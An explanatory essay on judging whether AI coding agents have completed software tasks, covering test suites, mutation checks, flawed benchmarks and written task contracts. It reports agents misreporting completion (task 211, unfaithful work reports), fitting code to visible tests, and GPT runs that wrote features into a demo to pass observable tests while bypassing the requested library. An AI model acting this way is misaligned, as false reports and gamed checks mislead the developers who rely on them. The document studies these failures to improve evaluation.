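# Task Contracts and Evidence: Judging Whether AI-Produced Software Is Complete

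## What it means for a software delivery to be complete

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits files, runs commands and hands over software with little supervision. When it reports that the work is finished, someone must decide whether to accept the software, and "finished" can mean several different things. In one logged session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a job called task 211, item by item, and confirm that everything was complete and the feature worked. The agent answered that it had reviewed the documentation checklist and the code and had performed "executable verification". It concluded that 10 of 10 tasks were in place and the functional chain was complete. In the next message, the developer reported that adding an extra IP address produced a database error because there was no `extra_ips` column.

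Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found this exchange among 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, drawn from 1,639 software repositories. They used a language model to pick out 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or pushed back. Two human annotators checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Task 211 is labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, as are about 23% of the episodes. Its cause is recorded as undetermined, which seems right, because the log doesn't show whether the agent never wrote the code that adds the column or wrote it but nobody ran it on the developer's database.

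### What the agent does and what it hands over

The model by itself produces only text. A program around it, the harness, gives it tools, instructions and stopping rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in a repeated cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request and its own instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request to use a tool, such as running a command, or a message for the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool request.

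Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer documentation. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code and the tests, edits the code, then runs the tests again and gets three passes. It then writes that it has fixed the bug and all three tests pass.

The harness has a large effect on how many tasks an agent completes. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in one harness and 79.8% in another. Any judgement about whether an agent delivers complete work therefore applies to the model and harness together.

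The user receives code, as new or changed files. If the software is for people who won't build it themselves, the user also receives a package, the file or bundle that those people install. The agent provides a work report, its own account of what it did and checked, which may be as short as its closing message.

### Terms

The examples below all concern one task. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, built a small web service with user accounts and notes, and planted a bug that made it reject email addresses containing a plus sign. Agents then had to repair it. (The two tests and the user journey are illustrations, not Schmalbach's own.)

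- A *requirement* is something the delivered software must do. Example: sign-up accepts `pat+newsletter@example.com`.
- A *constraint* is a condition that the software, or the work on it, must respect. Example: the agent installs no packages and uses no network.
- The *allowed scope* is the set of files, systems and behaviour that the agent may change. Example: the agent may edit the files on the task's list and no others.
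- *Evidence* is a recorded observation that bears on one requirement or constraint and belongs to one version of the software. Example: the saved response to a sign-up request with Pat's address, with a note of the version that produced it.
- A *unit test* checks one small part of the code in isolation. Example: the email-validation function, given Pat's address, returns "valid".
- An *end-to-end test* exercises the whole assembled system from the outside. Example: a script starts the service, signs Pat up, logs in and reads the account back.
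- The *delivered revision* is the exact version that the agent hands over. Example: the files as they stand when the agent sends its closing message.
- A *user journey* is the sequence of actions by which a user reaches the result the software was made for. Example: Pat signs up, logs in and saves a first note.

A task contract is a document, written before anyone judges the result, that states the requirements, the constraints, the allowed scope and the evidence needed for each.

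Evidence that a software delivery is complete must apply to the delivered revision. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes a case in which an agent updated a form and the server code behind it, got a successful build and reported that all changes were in place. The delivery was unfinished because the agent had pushed the work elsewhere. The successful build was good evidence about the local copy, but it did not show that the changes were in the delivered revision.

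### Four questions inside "done"

People use "done" to mean at least four things: that the agent has stopped, that the checks pass, that the software meets every requirement, or that the user can use the result. These are often true together, which is probably why people use one word for all of them, but any of the first three can be true without the next.

Of these questions, the harness can directly observe only whether the agent has stopped. Stopping doesn't show that the task is complete. Bolin points out that the closing message may be a question to the user, and a run can also end because it reached a cap on turns or spending. Anthropic tells developers to read the type of the final result to learn whether "the task succeeded or hit a limit", but a success result records only that the loop ended normally. According to *Loop engineering*, an Anthropic guide to its Claude Code agent,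 an ordinary session stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The user then checks the work by hand.

Checks can pass without examining what their names suggest. *Silent Success* (2026) documents a release gate, the last check before software goes out, that passed on checks it never ran. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a milder gap. One requirement called for a one-to-one match between an agent's tool calls and the results in a set of records. Both checking programs confirmed that every call had a result, but not that every result had a call, so they would have missed a stray result.

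A check can also run as its author intended and pass on software that does not meet the requirement. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and "flushing" sends it on at once. In Django, explicitly flushing one output object had no effect, and the task was to make it work. The official test writes a message, flushes, writes again, and then checks that a flush reached the underlying stream at some point. The model Qwen3-Coder made every write trigger a flush, so the test passed, but explicit flushes still had no effect. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called flush by itself, nothing reached the stream. The patch also caused a crash with output objects that can write but cannot flush, which had worked before.

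Tests sometimes miss a condition. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a database task in which newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables all had to get the same indexes. Two tests of this requirement passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But when a table's primary or foreign key already spanned several columns, the code exited before ensuring that the indexes existed.

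Completeness also depends on whether a person can use the software. An engineer at Anthropic asked an agent for a tool for making retro video games, with a level editor and a playable test mode. The application opened and looked about right. Game characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to input, because the connection between their definitions and the running game was broken. A more elaborate setup, in which a second model tested each stage against agreed criteria, produced a game the engineer could play. Even so, the engineer got stuck at a wall too high to jump, and nothing in the interface explained that users should create characters before filling a level. Nobody had written a requirement that walls be low enough to jump, and probably nobody would have thought to.

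*Silent Success* traces this distinction to a 1984 argument about computer networks by Saltzer, Reed and Clark. In their view, confirmation that a message reached another machine is of little use to an application, because what matters is whether that machine acted on it: "The acknowledgement that is really desired is an end-to-end one". The developer in task 211 had asked for that kind of acknowledgement but received a count of items.

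### Met, unmet and unknown

A delivery is easier to judge one requirement or constraint at a time, and each item can receive one of three verdicts. An item is *met* if the evidence shows that the delivered revision satisfies it, *unmet* if the evidence shows that it does not, and *unknown* if the evidence shows neither. An item can be unknown because nobody ran the check, because the result belongs to an earlier version, or because the check crashed before reaching what it was supposed to examine.

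A crash is the case people most easily mistake for a failure. Gao describes one in pytest, a program for testing Python code that was itself the software under repair. While working on a reported bug, a model edited a neighbouring function and deleted its return value. Pytest calls that function as it starts up, so it crashed before reaching any of the four checks Gao had selected, leaving all four results unknown. Gao then restored the return value, kept the rest of the model's edit and reran the checks. The three control checks passed, but the check for the reported bug failed, revealing an unmet requirement that the crash had hidden.

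Software may meet a requirement even when the check for it can't start. To test this, Gao planted two artificial faults in a Django function, each of which stopped the checks from starting. The two faults looked identical from the outside, but when Gao swapped in a working copy of the function during startup only, the target check passed for one and failed for the other. Gao stresses that a pass under these conditions still doesn't show that the software runs normally. In a real repair attempt on the same issue, an agent claimed a fix although both of the test suites it had requested came back unknown.

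Whether a verdict of unknown blocks completion depends on the rule chosen. Under Gao's rule, a completion claim is supported only if each named check has a passing result tied to the final version of the source, so an unknown blocks the claim. *NavHarness* (2026), a system for robot navigation, has a separate judge model that returns complete, incomplete or unknown when the robot proposes to stop searching. The robot can still close the task if the verdict is unknown.

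### False acceptance and false rejection

The choice of rule matters because a judge can make two kinds of error. One is false acceptance, which means passing an incomplete delivery and leaving whoever receives the software to deal with the faults. In task 211 that was the developer, who found the fault by running into it. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of their episodes the developer lost effort and trust but the system was not damaged. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to undo. The log shows a resolution in 9.33% of episodes, and in 91.49% of those the agent needed explicit pushback from the developer.

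These figures cover every kind of misalignment in the study, not only false claims of completion. They also include only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. They leave out faults that a customer finds weeks later, so accepting unfinished work may well do more harm than the figures show.

False rejection means sending back a complete delivery. The person who wanted the software waits for it, someone pays for another round of the agent's work, and the agent starts changing code that was already right. Gorinova and colleagues explain how this can happen on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Its tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, come from the change that a human programmer originally made. The tests can depend on which functions that programmer chose and how they are called, so a patch that fixes the bug through a different design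 may fail. This lowers the agent's score on the benchmark, and in a working project the same kind of test would cause a good repair to be sent back for rework.

When it is unknown whether a requirement is met, always assuming that it is can lead to accepting incomplete software, and always assuming that it isn't can lead to rejecting complete software. More evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes work.

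### Four views of what settles the question

There are four main views on how to judge whether a delivery is complete. The first is that software is complete when it passes the tests chosen for it. The second requires separate evidence for every item in a written contract. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) takes a similar approach, making acceptance depend on evidence suited to the risk of the task. The third, the product view, is that the software must build, install and let its user get the result it was made for. The fourth, independent review, requires a reviewer who did not produce the delivery to examine and accept it.

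## The view that passing tests are enough

The simplest rule for accepting software is to choose a set of tests, run them on the delivered revision and accept the revision if they all pass. Most comparisons between coding agents use this rule, and it has advantages over the alternatives.

### Why people trust tests

A developer who doubts the result of a well-built test can run it again and get the same answer. People who judge software by hand are less consistent. In *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), human testers and automatic tests judged the same small web applications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the testers agreed with each other at 0.86 and with the automatic tests at 0.74. The tests therefore came fairly close to a trained person's judgement.

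Tests are also easy to reuse. Preparing and checking the tests for one E2EDev application took an average of 3.5 hours, and after that anyone can run them on any number of attempts. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo et al., 2026) tried eleven combinations of model and harness on 110 game-programming tasks, which produced 1,210 submissions. Every agent faced the same tests on the same task. A panel of reviewers would be unlikely to read that many submissions with equal care.

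A persuasive report has no effect on a test result. In task 211, a test that added an extra IP address would have failed whatever the agent reported.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares ways of checking an agent's work by whether they are cheap enough to use at scale, how much of the user's intent they cover, and how well they resist an agent that tries to exploit them. Human experts cover intent well and are hard to exploit, but they are too expensive to use at scale. Judge models are cheap and cover much of the intent, but stronger agents learn to exploit them. Unit tests are cheap and fairly resistant to exploitation, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". The disagreement over whether passing tests are enough is mostly about this limited coverage.

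### How the method works

The standard version comes from SWE-bench, where each task starts from a bug that a human programmer has already fixed. The agent gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to produce its own repair. Two groups of tests then decide whether the repair is correct:

- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and must pass on the repaired code. They check that the agent fixed the problem.
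- *Keep-passing tests* pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards. They check that the agent broke nothing else.

In the sign-up service from the previous section, a fail-to-pass test would sign up `pat+newsletter@example.com`. A keep-passing test would check that the service still refuses an address with no @ sign. (Both are illustrations.)

The rule that combines them is strict. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and K the set of keep-passing tests, then

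accept the repair if and only if every test in F and every test in K passes.

This protects against partial repairs, but it also lets one faulty test reject a correct repair. Suppose a suite has 200 tests, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly failing a correct repair, independently of the others. The suite would then reject 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of correct repairs.

The tests are *hidden* from the agent while it works, because otherwise it could write code that satisfies those tests and little else. In training runs that the Qwen Team analysed, a Qwen model fitted its code to visible tests in 30% of attempts. Those attempts passed the final check 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts.

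To keep the tests hidden from the agent, La and colleagues grade each submission in a fresh container, an isolated environment separate from the one the agent used. They copy in the hidden tests only then, replacing any test folder the agent left behind. They also searched the logs of 1,202 of the 1,210 submissions and found no attempt to open the tests or the solutions.

Before using a test suite, its makers check that it distinguishes a broken program from a working one. The Qwen Team requires each suite to fail on the old code and pass once the human-written fix is applied.

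### From requirements to tests

E2EDev bases its tests on what the user should be able to do, whereas SWE-bench takes its tests from a programmer's change to the code. E2EDev has 703 tests for 244 requirements across 46 web applications. A language model drafted the requirements and tests from the source code of each finished application, and people then corrected about 20% of the requirements and nearly half of the tests.

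Each test begins as a scenario in ordinary language, with a starting state (given), an action (when) and an expected result (then). One application is a piano that people play in the browser. Its first requirement is that clicking a key plays the matching sound and highlights the key for 150 milliseconds. A scenario for this requirement goes roughly as follows:

- *Given* that the page has loaded and the keys are visible,
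- *when* the user clicks the white key labelled A,
- *then* the piano plays the sound, the key lights up, and the highlight is gone after 150 milliseconds.

A short Python script carries out each line in a real browser. The script has to find the right key in an application it wasn't written for, so the task description specifies an identifier for each key. The agent can otherwise design the code however it likes.

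Liu and colleagues count a requirement as satisfied only if all its tests pass. Claude Haiku 4.5, working in the GPT-Engineer harness, passed 69.4% of the tests but satisfied only 53.8% of the requirements.

The piano scenario also doesn't check whether the piano makes a sound. The script for the step "the piano plays the sound" contains only the Python instruction `pass`, which does nothing, so the step succeeds whatever the application does. A silent piano with working highlights would pass the scenario. Liu and colleagues confirmed that every test passes on the original applications, but that check can't detect an empty step, because an empty step passes on them too.

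### Testing the tests

A mutation check can find gaps like this. Someone plants a defect in a working program and runs the tests, and at least one of them should fail. For the piano, they could delete the line that plays the sound. The scenario above would still pass, which would show that it doesn't test for sound.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents write test suites, turns this into two measures:

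- mutation score = planted defects that the suite catches ÷ all planted defects
- validity rate = tests that accept the correct program ÷ all tests in the suite

A test suite needs to accept the correct program as well as catch defects. A test that fails on every program would catch every planted defect, so before calculating the mutation score, the benchmark discards tests that fail on the correct program. It also runs each suite three times on the correct program and removes any test whose result changes.

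SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench that experts screened for faulty tasks. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports a mutation check on 271 of its tasks, with defects planted in the code that agents had changed. The hidden tests caught 77.1% of the defects. Some of the defects they missed may be harmless, since a change to the code doesn't always change what the program does, but the tests probably still miss many real faults.

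A high mutation score can also mislead. If someone repairs a suite to catch a defect it missed, catching that defect the next time proves very little. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) used a stricter procedure, freezing a suite of twelve checks before asking an outsider to specify ten new defects. The outsider knew what the system did and what the checks were called, but not what was in them. The suite caught five of the defects. This result doesn't estimate how many ordinary bugs the suite would catch, because the outsider was trying to defeat it.

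### A near-perfect score without the library

Even a sound test suite can pass software that isn't what the user asked for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied this problem at Microsoft. AI agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made interface parts, moving it from React to Angular, two frameworks for building web pages. They had to deliver it as a library, meaning code that other programmers can build into their own applications. The task description, identical in every run, asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos". The original React code served as the specification, which left little doubt about how the table should behave.

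The test oracle, the standard for correct behaviour, was a suite of 222 browser tests. Each test compares one visible behaviour with the original table's, such as whether the sort arrow moves to the column the user clicks. The original table passes all 222. The library needs an application to display its table, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library.

There were three conditions:

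- *No access.* The agent never ran the tests. Ma and colleagues ran them after it had finished.
- *Access with a warning.* The agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw their names and whether they passed, but not their code. Its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- *Access without the warning.* The agent had the same tests but looser instructions. It could finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

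Two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each did three runs per condition in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, which makes 18 runs.

Besides measuring the test score, Ma and colleagues audited the library for four features that have to keep track of something: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they checked whether the demo called the library's code. If it didn't, the demo implemented the feature itself, and the library's code was either *unused* (it worked, but the demo never called it) or *absent* (the library had no code for the feature beyond perhaps its appearance).

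The table gives the number of tests passed in each run. The number in brackets is how many of the four features bypassed the library.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| Access with a warning | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| Access without the warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

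Without access to the hidden tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They had relied on their own unit tests, which didn't cover the interactive parts. The hidden tests worked well here because they exposed gaps the agents had missed.

With access, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of those eleven, at least one feature bypassed the library. Across the twelve runs, 12 of the 48 audited features did not use the library, and it was absent for another 8. Runs scored 222 both when the library did all the work, as in four of the Claude runs, and when it did none of the selecting, sorting or resizing, as in two of the GPT runs.

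A sorting test clicks a column heading in the demo and checks where the arrow goes. It passes whether the sorting code is in the library or in the demo. When it fails, the agent learns which behaviour is missing but not where the code belongs, and the quickest repair is often to write it into the demo. The plan in one GPT run was to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Another GPT run produced a single 1,758-line file with no library folder and scored 221.

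Ma and colleagues confirmed the audit with an ablation, which means disabling a part to see whether anything depends on it. They replaced the library method that controls a feature with one that does nothing, then reran that feature's tests. In a Claude run whose demo used the library, the number of resizing tests passed fell from 29 to 17. In a GPT run whose demo didn't use it, all 29 still passed. Both runs had originally scored 222 overall. None of the 12 unused features lost any passes, while all three used features that the researchers tested as controls did.

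The ablation amounts to a mutation check on the library, with about the largest defect possible. The suite missed it all 12 times because none of its tests ran the library's code for those features.

The study covers one task and two agents, and Ma and colleagues claim only that this can happen, not that it is common. Comparing the conditions is also complicated because the runs without access delivered no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each. Those agents therefore had no demo to copy features into. The same is true of the GPT run that scored 161, where the agent never ran the tests it was given. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests triggers the behaviour, but having a demo to put the code in may matter as well.

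### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail software that does what the user asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems. OpenAI audited the 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138:

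- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a particular implementation that the description didn't call for.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the description never mentioned.
- In the remaining 5.1%, there were other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. But 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty.

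One task, from the Python code checker pylint, is to make diagrams take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value to expect. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. A working repair that gives its function another name crashes before the tests begin. In another task, from the mathematics library sympy, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmer had fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

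A model can still pass tests like these if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An agent that made a sensible repair from the description alone would have failed the tests.

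OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews examined them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

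Some of these tasks reject correct work, but others have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the supervised agents did so in 4.1%. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the same tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, models must be passing some of the broken ones, equal to at least a tenth of all 731, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

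### The reply: write better tests

People who defend testing can answer that these are all faults in particular tests. SWE-bench took its tests from programmers who wrote them to check their own changes, not to judge anyone else's. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion and, rather than abandoning tests, asks for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

Some evidence suggests that purpose-built tests can be stronger. La and colleagues wrote such tests for games made with the widely used Unreal Engine. They confirmed that each suite fails on the starting code and passes on a reference solution. They also used a judge model to look for tests that demanded too much or too little, and two experienced game developers reviewed every task.

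Many of the tests also run the whole game, so they can catch faults that smaller tests can't. For example, when a hit lowers a player's health, a unit test can check the damage calculation, but only a test with a server and a second player connected can check that the new value reaches the other player's machine. La and colleagues found 64 submissions that passed every check confined to one copy of the game world but failed tests on a connected player's copy.

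Better tests would have helped with the data table as well. The examiner could replace the agent's demo with one that calls the library. Ma and colleagues did almost exactly this to score the runs without access. The 8 absent features would surely fail, but the 12 unused ones might pass or fail, since no browser test had run the library's code for them. The examiner could also hide the tests from the agent until the end, as SWE-bench does. That works for a single attempt, but in ordinary work someone who sends software back usually explains what failed, so after a few rounds the agent knows much of what the tests check.

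So the reply works well for weak tests, and for tests that require something the description leaves out. It works less well for tests that are too narrow, because the usual checks don't reveal them. The pylint tests accept the original programmer's repair, so they would get a perfect validity rate. Their fault only shows when somebody writes a different correct repair. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but they missed this fault, and at least 82 of the 500 problems were still faulty.

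A test also has to assume something about how to operate the software. E2EDev handles this by fixing the identifiers in advance, but that isn't possible when the agent is free to design the program from scratch. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation. Agents received only a requirements document for each of 50 Python projects. The projects' original tests didn't fit what the agents built, so a separate agent, which wasn't allowed to change the delivered code, rewrote them for each delivery. This lets the examiner reuse good tests, but it loses one of the main advantages of testing, that every agent faces the same tests.

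The hardest problem for the reply is a requirement that no test covers. The task description explicitly asked for a reusable library, but planting defects in the table's sorting code would never have revealed that no test checked for one. Somebody had to compare the description with the tests to find the gap. The Qwen Team adds that people often can't say everything they expect until they see a program that gets it wrong. This may be part of why maintainers reject some patches that pass every test.

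Agents leave out requirements fairly often. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the best agents fulfilled only about half of the requirements, and they missed the rest mainly by leaving them out rather than by writing faulty code. If the test suite leaves out the same requirement as the agent, every test can still pass.

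## Every requirement needs its own evidence: writing the contract

If the agent and the tests both omit a requirement, people can find the omission only by comparing the software with a separate list of what the client asked for. People who favour written contracts conclude that the list has to come first. To them, "complete" means that the delivery contains everything the agent owed, and nobody can judge that without a list that stays fixed while they judge.

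A client who tries out delivered software without a written list of requirements usually compares it with their memory of the request. Schmalbach argues that most projects already have an implicit contract like this, which people piece together from the prompt, the agent's file permissions and their own reviewing habits. But the agent and the reviewer may piece together different contracts.

### Three published forms

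Schmalbach's contract has four parts:

- The *task* gives the objective, the success criteria and the non-goals, meaning things the agent should leave out.
- The *authority* lists the files the agent may change, the commands it may run and the actions it must not take.
- The *work package* is what the agent hands back: the software, plus evidence such as the changed files, the test results and the known limitations.
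- The *acceptance context* names who reviews the work and by what criteria.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the contract differently. In this benchmark, coding agents build or extend other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Each requirement document has a goal, an interface, constraints and resources. The interface specifies how to launch the software and which files it must produce. The constraints limit what the coding agent may edit, install or call, and the resources are the data and services it can use.

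Adding the interface to the contract is useful. In the pylint task, an interface clause would have specified the function name that the hidden tests required and left the rest of the design open.

Wang and colleagues also treat constraints differently from the goal. In simplified form, their score is

score = V × average satisfaction over the test cases,

where V is 1 if the software launches, its output is readable and the agent changed only what it was allowed to, and 0 otherwise. One breach therefore cancels everything the software does well. A client who accepts only when every item is met doesn't need this device, because any unmet item already blocks acceptance. It matters when someone wants to give credit for partial work.

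AgentSWE also gives a reason to judge by the list rather than by examples. When building a new agent, the coding agents saw the full written requirement and two example cases. Wang and colleagues then graded the result on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. Eleven runs finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A client who relied on the examples would have accepted software that barely worked. However, the agents had the full requirement in all eleven runs, so a contract doesn't ensure that the agent meets it.

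In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from finished software. They took logs of developers' conversations with coding agents and had a language model reconstruct what each developer had asked for as a flat list of "obligations", each citing the messages that support it.

In one log, a developer asked the agent to think about improving the page that lists a site's posts. The agent suggested several improvements, and the developer answered "fix them all". Lu and colleagues list six obligations for this task. The first is that when there are ten pages and page 5 is open, the row of page numbers at the bottom must show a gap on both sides, as in 1 … 3 4 5 6 7 … 10. The citations show that the details came from the agent and that the developer approved them with that one reply.

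The model wrote these lists with the finished code at hand, so they don't show that anyone could have written them in advance. They do seem accurate. Engineers at a company whose logs Lu and colleagues used accepted the task statement in all 52 reviews that reached that stage, and called it an exact match in 84.6% of them.

Of the three forms, only Schmalbach's specifies what evidence the agent must return and who accepts it. The other two come from benchmarks, which use hidden tests instead. Only Lu and colleagues record where each item came from. A working contract can combine elements of all three.

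### From a request to a contract

Take an invented client, Ines, a freelance translator who has an old program for tracking her working hours and wants a better one. She writes to the agent:

"I need a small program on my laptop to track my hours. I want to put in what I did and for whom, correct mistakes, see each client's total for the month and get it all into a spreadsheet. It has to work on the train, and I can't lose the hours I already have."

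The first step is to split this into items that someone can judge separately. If the software could satisfy one half of a sentence but not the other, the halves are separate requirements. For example, the tracker might record hours correctly but lose Ines's corrections, so recording and editing belong in separate items.

Lu and colleagues' second obligation for the posts page fails this test. It requires each post's card to link to the post, each tag to have its own link, the page to use valid HTML and the links to work without JavaScript. If only the HTML is invalid, the obligation is unmet, but the verdict doesn't show what to fix. Requirements can also be split too far. Each field of a time entry could be a separate requirement, but Ines would send back a tracker missing any of them, so one item is probably enough.

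Next, each item gets a number so that a test or complaint can refer to it exactly. Lu and colleagues used this numbering in a mutation check, with up to five faulty versions of the finished software per task. Each version broke one obligation, and a test linked to that obligation had to fail. The first test suites missed 271 of 1,307 faulty versions, or 20.7%.

One of these tasks involved a list of permitted internet addresses. An empty list had to admit everyone, and a list containing only address ranges had to block any address outside them. The faulty version admitted everyone in both cases. The first test suite missed this because it only tested lists that mixed ranges with single addresses. Planting defects in the code at random might never have broken this requirement, but designing them from the list of requirements does so deliberately.

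Each item also needs a source, such as a message or an answer to a question, because an unsupported requirement is much easier to spot when the space for its source is empty. In *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) report that their company, HireNimbus, which runs software for small service firms, writes each contract in two passes. The first adds what the request leaves implicit, such as error conditions. The second removes requirements that nothing supports and rewrites clauses that have more than one reading. HireNimbus added the second pass because its first drafts asked for too much, and the agents treated every clause as mandatory.

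The second pass also looks for ambiguous requirements, such as Ines's monthly total. If she works from 23:00 on 31 March until 01:00, both hours could count towards March, or one could count towards April. An agent could build it either way and claim to have met the requirement, so somebody has to ask her which she wants.

A constraint needs wording that lets someone notice a violation. "Works without a network" leaves open whether the installer may download anything. A clearer requirement is that Ines can install and use the tracker with the network switched off. Checking that "existing data files stay readable" requires actual files to open, so Ines supplies three.

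The contract then states which changes the agent may and may not make. Ines's website is in the same repository as the tracker, so the agent may change only the tracker's folder. The three sample files are outside that folder so that the agent can't make them readable by editing them. Schmalbach also recommends stating whether extra work is welcome, because some reviewers in his study marked agents down for adding more tests than the task needed.

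For each item, the contract names the evidence that the agent or someone else has to provide. Agreeing on this in advance avoids a later argument about whether a screenshot is enough. It also affects what agents deliver. In Schmalbach's runs, no agent wrote a section on remaining risks unless the contract required one. Finally, the contract names the person who accepts the delivery and the rule that person applies.

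### The contract for the time tracker

Ines answers six questions before the agent starts, and the contract cites them as A1 to A6.

*Task contract: desktop time tracker, version 1*

- *Objective.* Ines can record her working hours and send each month's hours to a spreadsheet.
- *Non-goals.* Invoices, a phone version, and opening new data files in the old program.
- *Interface.* One installer for Windows 11. The export is a CSV file, a plain-text table that spreadsheet programs can open, with the columns date, client, start, end, minutes and note.
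- *Allowed.* Editing files in the folder `tracker/`, running its tests and building the installer.
- *Forbidden.* Changing any other file, including the three data files in `samples/`.
- *Extra work.* More tests are welcome. More features are not.
- *Acceptance.* Ines accepts the delivery if every item below is met for the delivered revision. One unmet or unknown item sends it back.
- *Changes.* Only Ines can change this contract.

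| Item | What it requires | Source | Evidence owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: record an entry | The user enters a client, date, start time, end time and note. After saving, the list shows the same values. | Request | End-to-end test that saves an entry and reads it back |
| R2: edit an entry | The user can change any field of a saved entry. The list and the monthly total show the new values, without a duplicate entry. | Request | End-to-end test that changes every field |
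| R3: monthly total per client | For any month, the tracker shows each client's total hours and minutes. An entry that runs past midnight counts on the day it starts. | Request, A1 | Test against totals worked out by hand, including an entry that runs past midnight at the end of a month |
| R4: export to CSV | The user can save a month's entries as a CSV file, with one row per entry. The file opens in Ines's spreadsheet program with commas and accented letters intact. | Request, A2 | The exported file and a screenshot of it open in that program |
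| R5: entries survive a restart | After the user closes and reopens the tracker, every saved entry is still there and unchanged. | A3 | Test that compares the entries before and after a restart |
| R6: installs on a clean machine | The delivered installer works, and the tracker starts, on a computer with nothing left over from development. | A4 | Screen recording of the installation and first start |
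| R7: a new user succeeds unaided | Someone who has never seen the tracker installs it, records an hour and opens the export in a spreadsheet. Any help counts as failure. | A5 | Screen recording of Ines's business partner doing this |
| C1: works without a network | With the network off, the user can install the tracker and do everything in R1 to R5. | Request, A4 | The checks for R1 to R6, repeated with the network off |
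| C2: existing data files stay readable | The tracker opens the three files in `samples/` and shows every entry with its original values. | Request | Test that compares each entry with a printout from the old program |
| S1: only the tracker's folder changes | Every file outside `tracker/` is the same in the starting revision and the delivered revision. | A6 | List of all files that differ between the two revisions |

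Ines's request covers R1 to R4 and the two constraints. R5, R6, R7, S1 and the rule about midnight came only from her answers. An agent working only from the request could have satisfied every sentence of it and still delivered a tracker that wouldn't install on her laptop.

### What clients leave out

The main objection to contracts is that clients can't supply a list like this. They don't mention what they take for granted, they don't know everything they want, and they change their minds. A contract that fixes the requirements at the start may therefore describe the wrong product, even if it is precise.

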